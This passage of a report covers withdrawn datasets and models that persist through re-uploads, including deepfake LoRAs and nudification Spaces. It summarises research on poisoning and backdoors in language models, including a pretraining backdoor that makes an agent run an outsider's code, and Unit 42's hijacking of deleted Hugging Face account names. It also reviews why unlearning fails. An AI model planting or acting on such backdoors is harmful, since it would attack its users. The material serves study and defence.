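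A team that used the dataset may still have illegal images on its disks, but a team that used only the classifier received a trained model and no images, so deleting files would not be the remedy. Many teams that used only the classifier may never have thought of themselves as users of the dataset.

Researchers have continued to use NudeNet's software. *SHIFT* (2026) used version 3.4.2 to count exposed body parts in generated images. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) used NudeNet both to train image generators not to produce nudity and to test the result. These uses show that a tool can remain popular under the same name after its dataset is withdrawn, but they do not show that the withdrawn data are still in circulation. The software has gone through several versions, and a newer one may have been trained on other images.

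### The stroke pictures on Kaggle

Kaggle is a Google-owned site where anyone can publish datasets for machine learning. One of them was described as containing 1,024 pictures of different stroke patients. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026), the statistician Adrian Barnett and the doctoral student Alexander Gibson found that many of the pictures showed people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial drooping. Others showed children and infants, and several showed film stars, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. Researchers had used the dataset to train a model meant to detect strokes in real time.

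Barnett told Kaggle that the dataset was scientific nonsense, but the company left it up. He then matched four of the pictures to an article in a Canadian dental journal. The journal complained about copyright, and by July Kaggle had removed the dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026).

The page now shows only an error message. Kaggle explains a removal to the uploader, but it did not answer a question about how it informs users. Someone who trained a model on the pictures would not learn from Kaggle that the dataset was gone or that it was medically worthless. If they found out the official reason, they might conclude that copyright was the only problem.

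Retraction Watch adds that researchers continue to use the dataset, including in at least two papers from 2026. Its report came out soon after the dataset was removed, so those papers are better evidence that people used the data despite its obvious faults than that they used it after the removal.

Another medical dataset on Kaggle provides stronger evidence that copies survive. It contained more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces, half labelled as autistic, that a retired engineer had collected from websites. Kaggle had removed it by May 2022. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* (2025) reports that the engineer uploaded it to another service and posted the link in comments on Kaggle. Two other users had published what appeared to be copies on Kaggle. These copies and comments disappeared only after The Transmitter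 asked about them, more than three years after the dataset's removal.

The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cite some version of the dataset, but it does not say how many researchers obtained the data after 2022. The publisher Springer Nature searched its own publications, planned to retract 38, and began alerting other publishers. This resembles the check that Luccioni and colleagues proposed for conferences, but it came after publication. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers later attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, but other publishers had still not retracted several papers, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*.

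Retraction also requires evidence, which a takedown can destroy. *Scientific Reports* retracted the stroke detection paper on June 29, and its editors wrote in the notice that the dataset could no longer be verified "through its original source". A locked copy, like the one in the FaceFeels example, would avoid this problem.

Kaggle has not removed two other datasets that Gibson and Barnett investigated, which contain tables of supposed patient data on stroke and diabetes. Their university, QUT (2026), reports that 125 peer-reviewed studies used them and that three of the resulting models showed signs of use in clinical practice. Both scored zero out of nine on a standard checklist for the origin of medical data. Kaggle replied that the datasets do not violate its terms of service.

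When Gibson and Barnett criticised one of the studies online, an author defended the data by listing 25 other articles that had used them. The journal retracted that study in April. In July a new paper on stroke prediction justified using the same kind of data by saying that more than 100 research articles had already done so, a figure taken from Barnett's own criticism of the dataset.

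## Withdrawn models and re-uploads

A withdrawn model can do harm more directly than a withdrawn dataset, because anyone who has its files can run it the same day.

### What a hub can do

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, states that Hugging Face hosted more than 2.9 million models in July 2026. The company can act on complaints, and it can delete a model's repository or block access to it. A milder measure is a gate, which makes people accept conditions before downloading the files. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company removed a model whose uploader had advertised it for cyberattacks, but a similar model by the same person stayed up behind a gate.

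None of these measures affects files that someone has already posted on another site or downloaded, including those in Hugging Face's local cache.

Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, web pages where visitors can try a model in their browser. Spaces run on the company's servers, so closing one stops it for everybody. But the model's files are separate, and anyone who has them can open another Space.

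### Four withdrawals

| What was withdrawn | Time in public | Reason given | First public copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM 2, a Microsoft language model | A few hours in April 2024 | A missed safety test | Within those few hours |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | Nearly two years, until August 2024 | No longer maintained | Date unknown; mirrors remained in 2026 |
| VibeVoice, Microsoft's speech generator | Less than two weeks, from August 25, 2025 | Use outside its stated purpose | By September 4, 2025 |
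| Models of real people on Civitai | Up to two and a half years, until May 2025 | Pressure from payment companies | Before the deletion, after Civitai had announced it |

Microsoft presented WizardLM 2 as one of the most powerful open language models, then deleted it because its researchers had skipped "toxicity testing", which checks how readily a model produces abusive text. By then several people had re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concludes that nobody can now remove it from the internet. But a missed test isn't evidence that a model is harmful. The copies may be no worse than other open models, and anyone who has one can test its toxicity.

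Microsoft's VibeVoice can turn a script into 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. Microsoft removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", according to the September 5 notice in *VibeVoice* (2025). The company gives no examples in the notice, though it warns on the same page that people could use realistic synthetic speech for impersonation and fraud.

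Volunteers had backed up the code by the day before that notice. They have developed it further since Microsoft withdrew the tool in September, and their version now lets users adapt the model to new voices.

The withdrawal was also partial. Microsoft still offers the smaller of the two original speech models, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, on Hugging Face and has released newer models in the family. It no longer offers the larger model, but a copy was on Hugging Face in August 2026. On that copy's page, the owner thanks another user for the re-upload it was duplicated from, so deleting the earlier re-upload would not have removed this copy.

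Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained partly on LAION-5B, the list of image links that turned out to include child abuse material. The Stanford Internet Observatory had identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit images. Runway removed the model from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024, a day before LAION published its cleaned list. ABC News reports that Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models and code it had not been maintaining. A few days before the removal, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still available. The timing suggests that his question had some effect, but Runway did not confirm this.

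People who copied the model also repeated Runway's explanation. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes a mirror that was still on the hub two years later. The mirror's owner states that the original is "deprecated" and that the mirror has no connection with Runway. The page warns of adult material in the training data but does not mention child abuse images, so a newcomer might think this is just an old model that somebody has kept available. The sample code loads the model from another mirror. The page shows no download figure, so it is unclear whether anyone uses this copy.

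### Civitai's advance notice

Civitai is a site where people share image models, many of them small add-ons called LoRAs that make an existing image generator depict a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 publicly available models for making deepfakes, most of them on Civitai, and found that 96% targeted women. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Users had downloaded the models almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each.

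In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people but give uploaders "a short period of time" before removing existing ones. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had begun to organise an archive earlier that month, when Civitai first indicated that its rules would change, and that the announcement greatly accelerated their work. They shared a tool that could transfer models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. In July more than 5,000 of these were on Hugging Face, and hundreds of people were still in the group finding and re-uploading them.

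The archivists gave the re-uploads names like "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users looked up a deleted model on a separate website, which linked to the copies. 404 Media's reporter found the models the same way, using a list from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. The list included a cryptographic hash for each deleted model, which Hugging Face could have used to search its files for exact copies.

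The 5,000 models are about a tenth of those Civitai deleted. This share is a minimum because the archivists were still working and may also have used other hosts.

Deleting everything without warning would probably have made the archive smaller, but not prevented it. After millions of downloads, many people already had copies of some of the models and could have re-uploaded them. But they would have had to find out who had which models, while the notice period let volunteers work through the collection when it was still in one place.

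Advance notice serves a legitimate purpose by letting people save their own work. Civitai could have disabled public downloads on the day of the announcement and still let each uploader retrieve their own files. Likewise, a dataset creator who gives users 30 days to adjust, as in the FaceFeels example, could stop new downloads at the start of that period.

### What Hugging Face removed

Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content created without explicit consent, but in July 2025 it did not explicitly forbid models of real people. Some of these models have non-sexual uses. For example, two of the re-uploads depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might want those for satire. But most depicted female celebrities, and Hugging Face did not reply when 404 Media asked what it planned to do about them.

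More than a week later, the models were still up. Transformer, a publication about AI, then sent Hugging Face the addresses of some it had found, including one designed to make sexual images of a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Hugging Face removed only some of these, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The company did not ban the main uploaders, whose accounts contained many similar models that Transformer had not listed. A spokesperson encouraged people to report any content that broke the rules.

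By June 2026 the model of the actress was gone. Most of the uploaders still had accounts, but some or all of their content had been removed. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that many other models of the same kind remained on the hub. One user was hosting more than a dozen models for making fake nude images of people in and around politics.

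Hugging Face seems to have mostly removed the specific models that journalists reported, so the number removed depended on how many links a journalist had time to collect. Its decisions have also been inconsistent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes an earlier case in which the company removed models that imitated Xi singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden.

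### Tools that work on any photograph

People who want fake nude images no longer need a model of the victim, because general image editors can alter any photograph. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain request to undress the person, and seven complied.

They also had a language model read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking their output, and none checked users' requests or uploaded pictures.

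To find out what people ask for, the researchers opened their own image-editing Spaces, which returned only an error message. In one week they received 1,081 different submissions, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture, and 6.7%, or about 53, targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people.

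Bouchaud and Semenzin treat the 73% as a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. But the figure could also be too high, because someone who wants to undress a person may have fewer other tools to turn to, and so may try several wordings, than a user who wants to remove a background. The researchers removed duplicate submissions but deliberately kept no record of who sent them, so they could not tell how many people made the requests. A language model classified the requests, with manual checks on a sample, and some of the people in the pictures may not have been real.

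The study did not examine the re-uploads from Civitai, but it suggests that removing all 5,000 from Hugging Face would solve only part of the problem, because people could still upload a classmate's photograph to an unmoderated Space. Spaces should be easier to fix, since Hugging Face runs them and could close those that fail a simple test.

The company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some image-editing tools, but said that filtering requests or scanning output across the whole platform was not technically possible. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company to explain this limitation and to say how many tools it had removed and how a victim could notify it. France's High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police reporting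 service, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

### The EU ban

Since December 2, 2026, EU law has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Nobody may put such a system on the EU market or use one to make such material. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* sets out fines of up to €35 million, or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

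According to the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers any system that lacks adequate safeguards if such images are a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical changes. A Space that undresses people on a plain request appears to fit that description.

The legal status of a model file is less clear. The AI Act treats a model as a component, which becomes an AI system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A LoRA for depicting a celebrity does nothing until someone loads it into an image generator. The Commission's draft guidelines, which are open for comment until January 8, 2027, may help settle the matter.

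Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that anyone who strips the safeguards from an open model such as Stable Diffusion is responsible for the result as a new system. This partly addresses a concern of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which had warned that making open-source developers liable for every misuse would hinder research and strengthen the largest companies. But authorities may then have to identify someone who appears online only under a username.

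In October, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommended in *Targeted and Ignored* that the ban also cover the misuse of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They noted that EU law sets no fixed deadline for platforms to remove sexual deepfakes, while the US and the UK require removal within 48 hours.

On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps off their services. Its announcement mentions no similar request to a model hub. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), though that is too soon to judge the enforcement.

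### Deleted names and strangers' models

Deleted names are a danger on Hugging Face, as they are on PyPI. Programs usually fetch a model by its author's account name followed by the model's name. Unit 42 found that anyone can register the name of an account its author has deleted. A stranger can then upload a different model under the same full name, and programs that still use that name will download it.

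If the author deletes the account, programs that load the model by name fail until a stranger takes the name, so their users have some warning. There may be no warning if the author first transferred the model to another account, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one and the programs keep working. Once a stranger registers the old account name and recreates the model's name, requests go to the stranger's model instead.

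Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry let customers run models from Hugging Face. Unit 42 found that both services still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. Its researchers registered abandoned account names and uploaded models containing code that would give them access to any system that ran them. They gained access on both services, although on Google's it was limited to an isolated environment. Unit 42 removed the code afterwards. It also found thousands of public code repositories that relied on account names a stranger could register.

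Google now checks every day for models whose authors have disappeared and prevents customers from deploying them. Unit 42 also reported the problem to Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it describes no similar change at either company and warns that the risk remains. Hugging Face could remove most of that risk by never letting anyone reuse the name of a deleted account, as PyPI usually blocks the names of malicious packages.

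Developers can protect themselves by specifying the exact version of a model, since a stranger's replacement will not match it. Unit 42 also advises companies to check the models they use in sensitive systems and keep their own copies. A change of ownership on the hub will not affect these copies, but they will also keep working if the author withdraws the model for a good reason.

### The case for keeping copies

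Companies that have built a product on a model may need the same version for years, because a replacement can behave differently. As with datasets, researchers and auditors also need copies of withdrawn models to test them and repeat experiments.

Some people copy models in case they are withdrawn. One Hugging Face account, described on Hugging Face's *backups* page, holds copies of 15 models, and its owner asks the company not to delete it. The copies include a component of VibeVoice, as well as DeepSeek's R1, which DeepSeek had not withdrawn. The numbers beside the models range from 5 to 39 and appear to be recent downloads, so the copies seem to be little used.

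There is a strong case for preserving WizardLM 2, because copies let outsiders investigate a model whose safety Microsoft had not fully tested. The case for preserving VibeVoice is harder to judge, because someone may depend on it to produce audio for harmless purposes, but Microsoft has not explained how serious the misuse was.

Researchers and companies have good reasons to keep Stable Diffusion 1.5, but these don't require a public copy. A university could give researchers controlled access, and a company could run a private copy with filters. The model's makers intended people to use it with a filter for explicit images, but anyone who runs their own copy can leave the filter out. The few Spaces that check their output mostly use this kind of filter.

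The argument for keeping deleted models covers very few of those that Civitai removed. *Deepfakes on Demand* measured the problem from the models' public descriptions, and Wagner and Cetinic's list records what Civitai deleted but does not contain the models. A victim might need a copy as evidence, but a court or the police could keep it. Models of politicians made for satire may deserve individual review, but that does not justify keeping thousands of models of women made without their consent.

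## What trained models keep from withdrawn data

Cleaning LAION-5B did not change models already trained on it, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. After LAION removed photographs of Australian and Brazilian children, Human Rights Watch said that those models "cannot forget the now removed images".

### How data change a model

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. To train a language model, a program gives it a passage, compares its predictions with the words that actually follow, and calculates an error, called the loss. For each weight, the program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

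new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The learning rate is a small number that limits how much each training step changes the model's weights. After billions of passages, every weight is the sum of many small changes, and the effect of any one passage is mixed with the effects of the rest. The finished model does not use the training data again, so if the developer deletes the data, the weights do not change.

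Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly find and delete one example's contribution to a model's weights, as one would delete a row from a database. Withdrawn data may leave behind memorised content, a learned ability or a planted behaviour, and showing that one of these is gone does little to show whether the others remain.

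A model has memorised an example if it gets that example right only because it trained on it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a standard score for this:

memorisation = (chance of giving the example's label after training with it) − (chance after training without it)

Suppose a photograph of a cat carries the label "chair". A model that trained on it might answer "chair" 90% of the time, and one that didn't might do so 1% of the time, which gives a score of 0.89. For a correctly labelled cat the two chances might be 98% and 97%, because thousands of other cats teach the same thing, and the score is only 0.01. (The percentages are invented.)

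Training on a set of examples can improve a model's performance on other problems too. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a developer who trains a model on worked mathematics solutions without permission and later has to remove them. It is easy to stop the model from answering those questions, but it may still be better at mathematics in general. Checking whether the data's influence is gone requires comparing the model with another trained without the solutions.

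A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the model's input. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass all of them.

### How much poison it takes

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data, which taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

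The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work reliably in any model with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much less predictable the output became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale means visibly garbled text, and the poisoned models' scores increased by more than 200.

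In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the data. The fine-tuning backdoor made a finished chat model comply with harmful requests, and using 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000 made little difference.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and does limited harm. Anthropic cautions in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, which earlier work had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first stage of training on web text, survives post-training, when developers turn the model into an assistant.

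A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained three sizes of model on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent run an outsider's code on the user's machine when the trigger appeared. The table shows the share of test requests on which the agent tried to run the code at least once in 32 attempts.

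| Model size (weights) | Trigger made of ordinary text | Trigger made of rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting results over 32 attempts exaggerates the risk in any single use, though an attacker who reaches many users needs to succeed only once. The amount of poisoned data was also large, at about 100 million tokens, some 240 times as much as in Souly's 250 documents. But the largest model still misbehaved occasionally when Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned data to one token in 200,000, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in Souly's documents.

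The backdoor had little visible effect right after pretraining. It appeared when clean post-training taught the model to work as an agent, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model might have concluded that the poisoning had failed. Capability tests would not have revealed it either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3%. All three model sizes are small by current standards, and it is unknown whether the upward trend continues in the largest models.

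Data poisoning can also work without a trigger phrase. Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety service. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The models still performed well on ordinary tests, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Searching for a secret phrase would not help, because the model has learned something false and may repeat it to any patient who asks about the subject.

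### One example among billions

A single tainted example among billions often doesn't matter. If a developer removes one ordinary cat photograph and retrains, the new model will be practically the same, because it will learn the same thing from the other cat photographs. Even 100 coordinated documents were too few to matter in Souly's experiments.

The argument that one record matters little in a large dataset is weaker for unusual examples. Triantafillou and colleagues cite research showing that models memorise atypical examples more strongly, because nothing else in the data would have led to the same answer. One patient's home address, for instance, has no near-duplicates from which a model could infer it. The chance that a model memorises the address may still be small, but the size of the dataset alone does not establish that.

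Testing the effect of removing one document at a time fails for coordinated poison. Removing any one of 250 poisoned documents would probably change nothing, because the other 249 would still plant the backdoor. Each document therefore looks harmless on this test, even though removing all of them would prevent the attack. Anyone investigating a withdrawn dataset has to consider the combined effect of the tainted examples.

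### Retraining from clean data

The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the bad data. Retraining a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). It also requires the original dataset, which people who only downloaded the model rarely have.

Retraining works fully only if the developer has found all the bad data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel and colleagues manipulated 1% of a training set, then retrained without the portion they treated as discovered. The harmful effects remained even when that portion was 80% of the manipulated examples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise argues that retraining is not a gold standard if unidentified poisoned data remains in the training set.

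Souly's numbers help explain why. If an attacker plants 500 documents and the developer finds 80% of them, 100 remain, which was too few to work in that study. If the attacker plants 1,500, the same search leaves 300, which would have been enough. The developer can't tell these cases apart without knowing how many documents the attacker planted.

Deleting all of the withdrawn data may not remove an ability from a model. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and retrains. The new model might still draw something very like Spiderman, because image generators combine what they have learned from other pictures. Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for removing particular examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. A person who wants their own photograph out of a model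 needs untraining, but a developer who wants a model to stop producing abuse images needs unlearning, because removing a list of known images will not be enough.

### Unlearning without retraining

Most researchers use "unlearning" more loosely, for methods that alter an existing model so that it resembles one retrained without the bad data. In the usual formal definition, the developer chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set R of possible models, the method must satisfy

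Pr[unlearned model is in R] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[retrained model is in R] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If both numbers are zero, nobody could distinguish unlearning from retraining, however many times they ran each. Practical methods for large models rarely come with a proof that they meet such a standard, so researchers test them by experiment.

The best-known negative result comes from Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They poisoned an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, then tried eight unlearning methods. The conditions were generous, since they gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. None of the methods could undo every kind of poisoning.

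Some methods came close to matching retraining on a single kind of poison. In one test, 750 poisoned pictures had lowered the classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. Further training on clean pictures raised it to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining from scratch. But the same method usually failed against poison aimed at specific pictures. Several methods also passed a common privacy check even though a stricter check still found traces of the poison.

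Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so reversing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. They also move the weights in a direction that clean examples barely affect, so a developer could continue training on clean data for a long time and undo little of the damage.

Later work has found other ways unlearning can appear to succeed when it has failed. A common method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the poisoned examples to increase the model's error on them. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, show that this may only redirect a backdoor. Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier label every article "Sports". Gradient ascent lowers the score for "Sports" and raises the scores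 for all other topics, so the trigger may now make the classifier label every article "Business". A developer who checks only for "Sports" will think the backdoor is gone. Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. This reduced the redirection in their tests, but the developer must know or reconstruct the trigger.

A model can retain information that it no longer outputs. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that recovered nearly 97% of supposedly forgotten postcodes by changing how the model's output was selected. The postcodes were still present in the scores the model assigns to possible next words.

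In other experiments, researchers briefly retrain an unlearned model to see what knowledge returns. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that the most knowledge tended to return after the unlearning methods that had looked most effective before retraining. On one model, two methods had reduced accuracy on the unwanted subject almost to the level of guessing, and retraining restored about 27 percentage points. Recovery isn't always evidence of hidden knowledge, though. A third method had damaged the whole model, and retraining also raised general accuracy from 26% to 55%, so it was partly repairing that damage.

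Some results are encouraging. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to existing unlearning methods that reduced how much later retraining could recover, even when the compared models had initially forgotten equally well. In tests on summarisation software, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) found that gradient ascent largely reversed the effects of poisoning. Full retraining reversed them completely and took 18 minutes, so there is little reason to use gradient ascent instead on models that small.

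*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for someone who has only the model file. It calculates a correction to the weights from a small set of examples that have the same type of corruption but can come from elsewhere. The method nearly eliminated backdoors without access to the original data. But the user must already suspect what type of corruption is present, and *MUBox* (2025) found that success at removing poison varies considerably with the type of attack.

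Removing one backdoor from a model can also remove others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with up to eight backdoors each, and trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. The same amount of training on clean text alone disabled neither. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant and then remove their own backdoor, in the hope of also removing any that an attacker had planted.

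This would be very useful if it worked against real attackers, since a developer would not need to know their triggers. However, all eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, and the models may just have learned to ignore such phrases. Backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. An attacker who had read the study could also design a backdoor to be as different as possible from the ones developers are likely to practise on.

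### Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights, including any backdoor in them. Whether the backdoor lasts depends on how the attacker planted it and on what the new training changes. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes one design that still worked 99–100% of the time after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. The success rate fell to 67% when the researchers updated all the weights and left out examples of the original task. The model's accuracy on that task also dropped, to 81%, so the training that weakened the backdoor also weakened a skill the owner probably wanted to keep.

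Long training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and a language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The rate differed between three ways of mixing in the poisoned data, even though the backdoor had worked almost perfectly in all three at the start. Bouger's clean training lasted only 20 steps, which may be why it had no effect. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on a few thousand of its own documents is closer to Bouger's case, so it can't rely on that training to remove a backdoor.

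Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. Averaging a poisoned model with clean ones might weaken a backdoor enough to disable it or might leave it working, and the results on fine-tuning do not show which.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. A student that starts from random weights learns only from those outputs, so it has little opportunity to learn a backdoor if the trigger never comes up during distillation. A trigger made of ordinary text, like the one in Hu's experiment, is more likely to come up by accident. False medical beliefs would pass to the student easily, because the teacher states them in normal use.

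Distillation can also help remove what a model learned from withdrawn data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that a few steps of fine-tuning could easily reverse ordinary unlearning, but that adding distillation afterward made it much harder to reverse. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute. The tests used artificial language and arithmetic tasks. The saving is also modest for a developer whose original training cost millions.

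None of these repairs changes existing copies of the old model, or models that other people made from it. Similarly, deleting the poisoned records in SkillJack left the agent's skills in place.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes required companies to delete models along with data. It alleged that Everalbum, the company behind the photo storage app Ever, had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photographs of people who had deactivated their accounts. The FTC's 2021 order required Everalbum to delete those photographs, the facial measurements it had taken without users' express consent, and any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photographs.

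In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled FTC allegations that their weight-loss app for children had collected data from users under 13 without proper parental consent. The companies paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms built with it.

Deleting a whole model avoids the uncertainties of unlearning. Memorised content, abilities and backdoors all disappear from that copy, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that any particular child's data had a measurable effect. But the company also loses everything the model learned from data it was entitled to use. That may be reasonable for a company that broke the law, but it would be a severe response to one person's request to remove their data.

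Both orders required the company to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, in which lying is a crime. Such a statement can cover the company's own servers and backups, but it is much weaker evidence about a model file that a customer downloaded earlier or a model that someone else fine-tuned from that file. To check those copies, the FTC would first need to know who had received the file. An inspector who then found a suspicious model on a customer's server could not identify its training data from the weights and would need other evidence of the model's origin.

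## How to recognise a copy

Investigators can learn little about a model's training data from its weights, but they can often tell which other model it came from. Before they can use this evidence, or search for copies of a withdrawn dataset or skill, they have to decide what counts as a copy. The table gives four standards, and each example after the first meets its own standard but fails the one above it.

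| Standard | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same bytes | The two files agree in every bit | A model and an untouched re-upload |
| Same content | The text, picture or weights agree, apart from format and rounding | A model and a copy that stores each weight less precisely |
| Same origin | One came from the other, or both came from a common ancestor | A model and a version that somebody has trained much further |
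| Same harmful behaviour | Both do the same harm | Two skills whose authors separately asked a language model for help and got the same invented package name |

Researchers disagree about what "same origin" means. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calls two models independent if their training started from different random weights. By that rule, a student model distilled from a poisoned teacher is independent of the teacher, even if it has learned the same false medical claims. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) counts distilled models as relatives. Someone tracing an incident needs this wider definition, because the student may harm patients too.

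Two skills can share an origin without both being harmful. In a study of agent skills, Zhu and colleagues identified 22 that contained the password stealer from the ClawHavoc campaign, then looked for similar skills. The closest matches scored 0.94 to 0.96 out of 1 for similarity, but most contained only the legitimate skill that the attackers had copied. Only three also contained the malicious program. A registry that deleted every similar skill would have removed mostly harmless ones.

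### Exact copies

Two files with the same cryptographic hash are identical in every byte, since accidental matches are practically impossible. To compare hashes, the investigator needs either the suspect file or a hash of it that the host has already computed, as well as a hash of the original that somebody recorded or can still calculate.

Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes two archived files of the model that Runway withdrew. The uploader describes the first as hash-identical to Runway's file, a claim that anyone with the original hash can check in seconds. The second is a half-precision conversion with added descriptive data. Half precision stores each weight in 16 bits instead of the usual 32, so a weight of 0.1234567 becomes about 0.1234741. The converted model should produce almost the same images, but its hash does not resemble the original's.

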